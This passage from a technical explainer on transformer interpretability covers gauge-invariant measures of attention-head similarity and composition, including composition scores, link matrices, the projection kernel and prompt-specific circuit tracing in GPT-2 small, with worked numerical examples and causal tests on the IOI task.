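tr(B_1^T B_2) = tr[(W_Q1 W_Q2^T)(W_K2 W_K1^T)]

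Both brackets are d_h × d_h matrices. A gauge transformation of the second head cancels between them, and one of the first head cancels because the trace is cyclic. Dividing the trace by the product of the norms of B_1 and B_2 gives a cosine between −1 and 1.

For example, let the first head be the running example with B_1 = diag(3, 1), and let the second have W_Q2 equal to the identity and W_K2 = diag(1, 3). The trace is 3 + 3 = 6 and both norms are √10, so the cosine is 0.6. With the sheared weights for the first head, the brackets are

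[[1, 0], [−1, 1]] and [[3, 0], [3, 3]]

Their product is diag(3, 3), and the trace is still 6. But the cosine between the two query matrices is 1 with the original weights and 0.82 with the sheared ones.

O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* to check whether a memory-saving design makes heads more alike. In their design, all the heads in a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix, and each head adds its own low-rank correction to both. With it, a model with 2.5 billion parameters stores only about 48% as many numbers for earlier tokens.

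They collect the cosines between all 18 heads of a layer in a table and subtract the part common to all heads, a step called centring. If v_1, v_2 and so on are the eigenvalues of the centred table divided by their sum, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ_i v_i log v_i)

This measures how many independent directions the heads occupy. The table below gives it as a percentage of the number of heads.

| Design | Before centring | After centring |
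|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| Shared keys with corrections | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| One key matrix per three heads | 95.4% | 91.7% |
| One key matrix for all heads | 86.2% | 91.0% |

The new design hardly reduces diversity by this measure. But centring always removes one dimension, so the highest possible score with 18 heads is 17/18, or 94.4%. Standard attention almost reaches this limit, so it is hard to distinguish one good design from another by their scores.

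Untrained heads would also score close to the maximum in every row of the table. If the query and key matrices had independent random entries, the cosine between two heads would typically be about 1/d, or 0.0004 in this model, and only about 0.002 if all heads shared one key matrix. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that heads with fully shared keys compensate by making their queries more diverse, but the 91.0% figure could arise without this.

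Their models also normalise queries and keys, so the cosine compares only approximations to what the heads do.

A closer match to behaviour would weight the comparison by the token covariances C_x and C_y, as the weighted SVD does:

tr(B_1^T C_x B_2 C_y)

For centred, randomly paired tokens, this is the average product of the two heads' scores, before division by d_h. It would reveal heads that score real tokens similarly even though their QK matrices differ in directions the tokens rarely use. It would still miss cooperation like that in the two-factor example, where the heads attend to opposite tokens and share both updates through their OV matrices.

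## Reading the composition of heads from their weights

A head can use what heads in earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. The later head must read directions that the earlier head writes to, so the weights should contain some evidence of which heads work together. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, so a reliable way to find the important pairs without running the model would save a lot of work.

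### How an earlier head enters a later one

Write H_1 for the OV matrix W_O1 W_V1 of the earlier head, and B_2 and H_2 for the QK and OV matrices of the later one. Suppose that the earlier head attends from x entirely to a token p, and from y entirely to a token r. If we ignore all other components, the later head receives x + H_1 p and y + H_1 r. Its score, before the division by √d_h, is

(x + H_1 p)^T B_2 (y + H_1 r) = x^T B_2 y + p^T H_1^T B_2 y + x^T B_2 H_1 r + p^T H_1^T B_2 H_1 r

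The term p^T H_1^T B_2 y is query composition, because the earlier head has changed the later head's query. The term x^T B_2 H_1 r is key composition, and the last term involves both. If the earlier head spreads its attention over several tokens, a weighted average replaces p or r.

When the later head attends to y, it writes H_2 y + H_2 H_1 r. The second term is value composition, which moves information from r to x in two steps. The two heads act like a single "virtual head" with the OV matrix H_2 H_1, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. For example, two previous-token heads in sequence make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Query and key composition don't reduce to a virtual head, because they change where the later head attends.

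Induction depends on key composition. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the previous-token head attends from y, "Sally", to r, the first "Aunt", so the term x^T B_2 H_1 r compares the second "Aunt" with the first. The comparison works if B_2 H_1 gives high scores to matching tokens. Elhage and colleagues checked this by multiplying B_2 H_1 on both sides by the token embeddings and computing the eigenvalues. These were overwhelmingly positive for all the induction heads in their two-layer model, as expected of a matrix that matches each token with itself. A strong link between two heads doesn't by itself make the eigenvalues positive, so the positive eigenvalues support the explanation.

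Elhage and colleagues also measured how much value composition matters in that model. They ran it repeatedly with every attention weight frozen, giving each head only inputs that had passed through a limited number of earlier heads. The change in loss from one run to the next measures how much paths through one more head matter. Virtual heads made little difference, though they expect these heads to matter more in larger models.

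### The composition score

To find composing heads, Elhage and colleagues divide the norm of each product by the norms of its two factors:

query composition: |H_1^T B_2| / (|H_1| |B_2|)

key composition: |B_2 H_1| / (|B_2| |H_1|)

value composition: |H_2 H_1| / (|H_2| |H_1|)

A gauge transformation M leaves B_2 unchanged, and a gauge transformation N leaves H_1 and H_2 unchanged, so all three scores are gauge-invariant in both heads.

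The scores lie between 0 and 1, but they need a baseline because even heads that used random directions would have an expected score of about 1/√d, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues subtract an empirical estimate of this baseline, and report that most pairs of heads score much lower than random matrices. The highest possible score also depends on rank. If both matrices have 64 equal singular values and the later head reads exactly the directions that the earlier one writes, the score is only 1/8. It reaches 1 only if both matrices have rank one, so the score tends to be higher when heads are connected through fewer directions.

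### The small matrix that links two heads

One can write the product for key composition as

B_2 H_1 = W_Q2^T (W_K2 W_O1) W_V1

The matrix in brackets has only d_h rows and columns, and it contains everything that passes from the earlier head's output to the later head's keys. It is tempting to decompose this link matrix directly, with one singular value for each channel between the heads. But each head has its own gauge. If M acts on the later head, and N acts on the earlier one by changing W_V1 to N W_V1 and W_O1 to W_O1 N^(-1), then

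W_K2 W_O1 becomes M W_K2 W_O1 N^(-1)

M and N are independent, so they do not cancel. Multiplying the link matrix by invertible matrices preserves its rank, which is the number of independent directions that can pass between the heads, but not its singular values. For example, if the link matrix is invertible, setting N equal to it and leaving the later head unchanged turns the link matrix into the identity.

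Suppose the later head is the running example, with W_Q2 the identity and W_K2 = diag(3, 1), and the earlier head has W_V1 the identity and W_O1 = diag(3, 1). The link matrix is then diag(9, 1), which suggests a strong first channel and a weak second one. Applying N = diag(9, 0.1) to the earlier head changes its matrices to W_V1 = diag(9, 0.1) and W_O1 = diag(1/3, 10). The link matrix becomes diag(1, 10), which suggests the reverse, although B_2 H_1 is still diag(9, 1) and both heads behave exactly as before.

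Rank is safe but rarely informative. Two random 64-dimensional heads in a 768-dimensional stream almost always have a link matrix of rank 64, so a full rank is no evidence that two heads communicate. The singular values become meaningful only after fixing the gauge of both heads, and the answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Singular values in the example |
|---|---|
| Rows of W_Q2 and W_V1 orthonormal | 9 and 1 |
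| Both heads balanced | 3 and 1 |
| Rows of W_K2 and columns of W_O1 orthonormal | 1 and 1 |

Making W_Q2 and W_V1 orthonormal puts all the strength of both heads into the link, so the link has the same singular values as B_2 H_1 and its norm is the numerator of the composition score. Balancing splits each head's strength evenly between its two matrices, so only the square root of that strength enters the link. If W_K2 and W_O1 are orthonormal instead, the link depends only on the angles between the directions head 1 writes to and the directions head 2 reads from.

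Elhage and colleagues computed a gauge-dependent quantity by mistake. To save time, their code moved a factor from one end of the matrix product to the other, which preserves traces and eigenvalues but not norms. For key composition, it computed either |W_K2 H_1 W_Q2^T| or a similar expression. A gauge transformation changes the matrix inside this norm to M W_K2 H_1 W_Q2^T M^(-1), which generally has a different norm. The published diagram showed induction heads composing with a single previous-token head, but the corrected version shows that two of them also compose with a head that attends to the last several tokens.

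### Scoring one singular component at a time

In larger models the composition score is noisy. *Talking Heads* tested it on links in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified in the IOI task, and these links did not reliably score higher than links between random heads. In the IOI task, head 3.0 detects repeated tokens and passes information to the inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 through their values. The inhibition heads then steer name movers, such as head 9.9, away from the repeated name.

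The remedy in *Talking Heads* is to split the earlier head's OV matrix into its SVD terms σ_i u_i v_i^T and score each one separately. For query composition, the score of a term simplifies to

|B_2^T u_i| / |B_2|

The singular value cancels, so each term's score measures how strongly the later head's query side reads the direction u_i. The squared score of the whole head is the average of the terms' squared scores, weighted by σ_i², so it can hide a link carried by only a few terms. Suppose that all 64 terms have the same singular value, one scores 0.3, and the others score 0.036, as random directions would. The whole head then scores only 0.052.

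Single terms stood out in some links. In the link between heads 8.6 and 9.9, the term labelled 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6, and head 3.0 linked to the inhibition heads mainly through two terms. There was no such outlier in the key composition of an induction head, which probably needs a broader link because it has to match thousands of different tokens.

The researchers then edited the weights by setting one singular value to zero and splitting the result into balanced value and output matrices. They measured how much more attention head 9.9 gave to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring term from an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. In another test, they kept only one term in each inhibition head. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3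 when they kept the terms chosen for their composition, and to 0.04 when they kept the terms with the largest singular values. The later head's weights were therefore much more useful for finding these links than the size of the earlier head's singular values.

These directions control which name a later head suppresses, based on the name's position. One end of 8.10.1 makes head 9.9 avoid the first name, and the opposite end makes it avoid the second. To test whether this affects the answer, the researchers exchanged the inhibition components between closely matched prompts. This removed 97.5% of GPT-2's preference for the correct name but changed its answer in only 35% of cases. In earlier work, a direction optimised for this purpose removed 111.5% of the preference and changed the answer in 45.1% of cases.

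They also used three of these components on another task, in which the model reads a list of objects, then the same list with one object missing, and must name the missing object. Setting the components according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. Because this intervention requires the position of the right answer in advance, it shows that the link can control the model's choice but is not a practical way to improve the model.

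### Comparing subspaces by their angles

The composition score also depends on whether the large singular values of the two matrices lie along the same directions. In the two-dimensional example, the key-composition score is 0.91 when B_2 and H_1 both equal diag(3, 1). It falls to 0.42 if H_1 is diag(1, 3) instead, although both heads still read and write the whole plane. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, remove this dependence by comparing only subspaces.

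Their measure uses principal angles. One takes the smallest angle between any direction that the earlier head writes and any direction that the later head reads, then repeats the search among directions orthogonal to those already found. For heads with d_h dimensions, the projection kernel is

cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_(d_h)

When W_K2 has orthonormal rows and W_O1 has orthonormal columns, the singular values of the link matrix W_K2 W_O1 are the cosines of the principal angles between the row space of W_K2 and the column space of W_O1. If the two subspaces share k directions and are otherwise orthogonal, the squared cosines sum to k. For random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the sum averages 64²/768, or 5.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

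Gauge transformations do not change the subspaces, so the projection kernel is gauge-invariant in both heads. It also suits models with RoPE. *Talking Heads* could not compute query and key composition scores for these models, which have no single B. But rotation leaves each head's subspaces unchanged, so one value of the projection kernel covers every distance.

Yamagiwa and colleagues object that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads changes the composition score. This changes the coordinates of the residual stream, not those of a head, and it generally changes the projection kernel too, because it alters angles. Normalisation rules out most such coordinate changes anyway, so the objection doesn't favour one measure over the other.

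Across all pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures rank links similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations are only −0.25 to 0.19, so the choice of measure matters most for the links a researcher would want to investigate. To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the pairs by score and checked whether the top pairs contained heads from a list of 36 with known roles related to the IOI task. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking scores roughly 0.25, the share of heads on the list. The link-matrix score is the norm of the link matrix divided by the norms of its two factors. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures for comparing matrices.

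| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Gauge-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | yes |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | yes |
| Link-matrix score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | no |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | no |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | no |

The projection kernel is clearly best for queries and keys but not for values. Gauge invariance alone doesn't make a measure useful, since the composition score did worse than the link-matrix score in every column. The gauge-dependent measures probably work as well as they do because training leaves real heads fairly close to balanced. They could give quite different results on an equivalent model with different weights.

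The projection kernel also had the highest average in the two other models tested, with 0.268 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, compared with 0.141 and 0.190 for the composition score. A measure can score well on this test by picking out known heads, whether or not it connects them correctly. The strongest links give some further support, since they include links from inhibition head 8.10 to head 9.6 and two backup name movers, and from previous-token heads to induction heads. But even the top 30 links of each type leave out some that Wang and colleagues found.

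A further check compares pairs of matrices that pass no information between them, such as an earlier head's value matrix and a later head's output matrix. The overlaps between these two are the closest to random. Overlaps between an earlier head's outputs and a later head's inputs are much further from random, but so are overlaps between the query matrices of different heads, which also pass no information between them. Heads overlap when they read the same directions that many heads read, so a large overlap need not mean that training built a link between two particular heads.

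The same measure picked out head 4.7 (L4H7) as a hub. Its value matrix reads directions that many earlier heads write, and its output matrix writes to directions that many later heads read. It mostly attends from each token to itself. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that it relays information to later layers, but acknowledge that the residual stream already carries information forward. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some heads that attend to the current token delete information by writing its negative, and L4H7 could be one of them. The projection kernel squares its cosines, so it cannot distinguish relaying from deleting. The signs of the eigenvalues of the head's OV matrix would give a first clue, but removing the head would be a better test.

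### Tracing a link on a given prompt

A score computed from weights is the same for every text, but the links a model uses need not be. Franco and Crovella start instead from a head that puts more than half its attention on one token. They select the few SVD terms that account for its score, and call an earlier head's share its contribution. If the earlier head added the vector o to the attending token, its contribution is

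Σ_k √σ_k (u_k · o)

The sum runs over the selected terms, with the sign of each u_k chosen so that u_k · x is positive. The method keeps the smallest set of earlier heads that together supply at least 70% of the total, then repeats the procedure for each of them.

When the SVD fixes the gauge, o adds √σ_k (u_k · o) to one query coordinate, so the trace does not depend on M. It can still depend on the key bias, which they fold into B as Ahmad and colleagues do. But the formula leaves out the size of the matching key coordinate. In the running example with B = diag(3, 1), x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 1), suppose that one head wrote (1, 0) into x and another wrote (0, 2). These outputs add 3 and 2 to the score, but the formula gives 1.73 and 2, which reverses their order. Using o^T B y, restricted to the selected terms, would avoid this.

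Franco and Crovella used selected SVD terms to trace back from three name movers on 256 IOI prompts. The links that appeared on more than 170 prompts involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known heads that the trace could have reached. The trace also included heads that earlier work had not discussed, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds an inhibition head. A trace that used the whole residual vectors instead missed most of the known heads.

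*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* refines this approach by testing each earlier component along one singular direction at a time. This gives a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small over 7,000 candidate signals on the query side. The circuit keeps only enough of them that removing them breaks the head's attention. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 links, compared with 205 nodes and 639 links under a 2025 version of the method. In Gemma-2 2B, the number of links fell from 7,086 to 215.

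These smaller circuits are easier to read, but the stopping rule can leave out redundant links. If ten signals contribute equally to a head's attention and removing any three is enough to break it, the circuit includes three of them and omits the other seven.

The traces also show that the same heads pass different signals on different prompts. IOI prompts can name the recipient first, as in "Mary and John … John gave", or second, as in "John and Mary … John gave". GPT-2's circuits split cleanly into two groups by this order, while Pythia-160M's depend more on the exact wording. In GPT-2, the signals that head 9.9 receives at the final token in one group have negative cosine similarity with those in the other. When the recipient comes second, an automatic description of the main signal is "second item in a parallel pair". This fits the earlier finding that opposite ends of one inhibition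 direction suppress the first and second name. A composition score would give the link between two heads the same value for both orders.

A similar pattern appeared in mGPT, a multilingual model. It used many of the same heads for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but some of the signals between those heads differed by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though with only six language pairs this evidence is suggestive at best.

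### When a strong link has little effect

The main objection to reading composition from weights is that the weights show which messages a later head could receive, not which it does receive. An earlier head may have the right OV matrix but rarely attend to a token that contains the relevant feature. It may also write the same vector at every position, in which case key composition adds the same amount to every score and the softmax cancels it. The composition score would be just as high in both cases.

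Components between the two heads can also weaken the first head's effect on the second. If a head writes a vector of length 5 into a residual stream of length 50, and later layers increase the stream's length to 200, normalisation reduces the head's share from 10% to 2.5%. Franco and Crovella correct for this with a scale factor measured on each prompt, which can't be calculated from attention weights alone. Later components can also remove the head's output. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, as one would expect if the neurons erase their input from the residual stream.

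The composition measures above also miss links that run through MLPs, where an earlier head influences a later one by changing what an MLP writes. The prompt-specific method counts an MLP's output as a possible signal but does not trace which heads caused the MLP to produce it. Elhage and colleagues note that MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so these omissions could be large.

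One can allow for the sizes of activations without tracing individual prompts. Let C_o be the covariance matrix of the vectors that the earlier head actually writes, and C_x that of the residual vectors of attending tokens. For randomly paired tokens, after subtracting averages, the average squared contribution of key composition to the score is

tr(B_2^T C_x B_2 C_o)

This quantity is gauge-invariant and is small when the earlier head writes little or writes nearly the same thing everywhere. It would still count signals that do not affect the model's answer, so it could shorten the list of candidates but not replace interventions.

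### How often links pass a causal test

No study has measured what share of the links read from weights has a real effect. The best evidence for the method comes from the inhibition heads. Removing the best-scoring component had a clear effect in three of the four heads, but before looking at the weights, the researchers already knew from Wang and colleagues' interventions that all four mattered.

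A search that starts from the weights is a harder test. *Talking Heads* looked for unknown links into head 9.9 and found strong candidates in four heads, of which 8.3 scored highest. Removing head 8.3's best-scoring component changed the inhibition measure on the IOI task by less than 0.01. The link might serve another purpose, since head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly continue the text. For example, it attends to "pork" more strongly from "eating" than from "drinking". On web passages chosen because they activated head 8.3, adding a large negative multiple of the component's output direction slightly increased head 9.9's attention to the same words on average. The effect varied between examples.

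Franco and Crovella traced their links with activations as well as weights, and these links did better. Removing them almost always hurt GPT-2's performance on the IOI task. But removing some links at the input to head 9.6 improved the model's answers, even though it lowered the head's attention score as predicted. These links are real, but their effect on the answer is the opposite of what one would expect, perhaps because other heads compensate. Yamagiwa and colleagues judge their links mainly by agreement with known heads, so a high projection kernel score is not evidence of a causal effect.

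A fairer estimate would come from removing the 50 highest-scoring links under each measure, and 50 random links between the same layers, one at a time on ordinary text. Each removal should change only the later head's input, so that other heads still receive the earlier head's output. Counting how many removals change the later head's attention, and how many change the model's predictions, would separate links that carry a signal from links that matter for the model's output.
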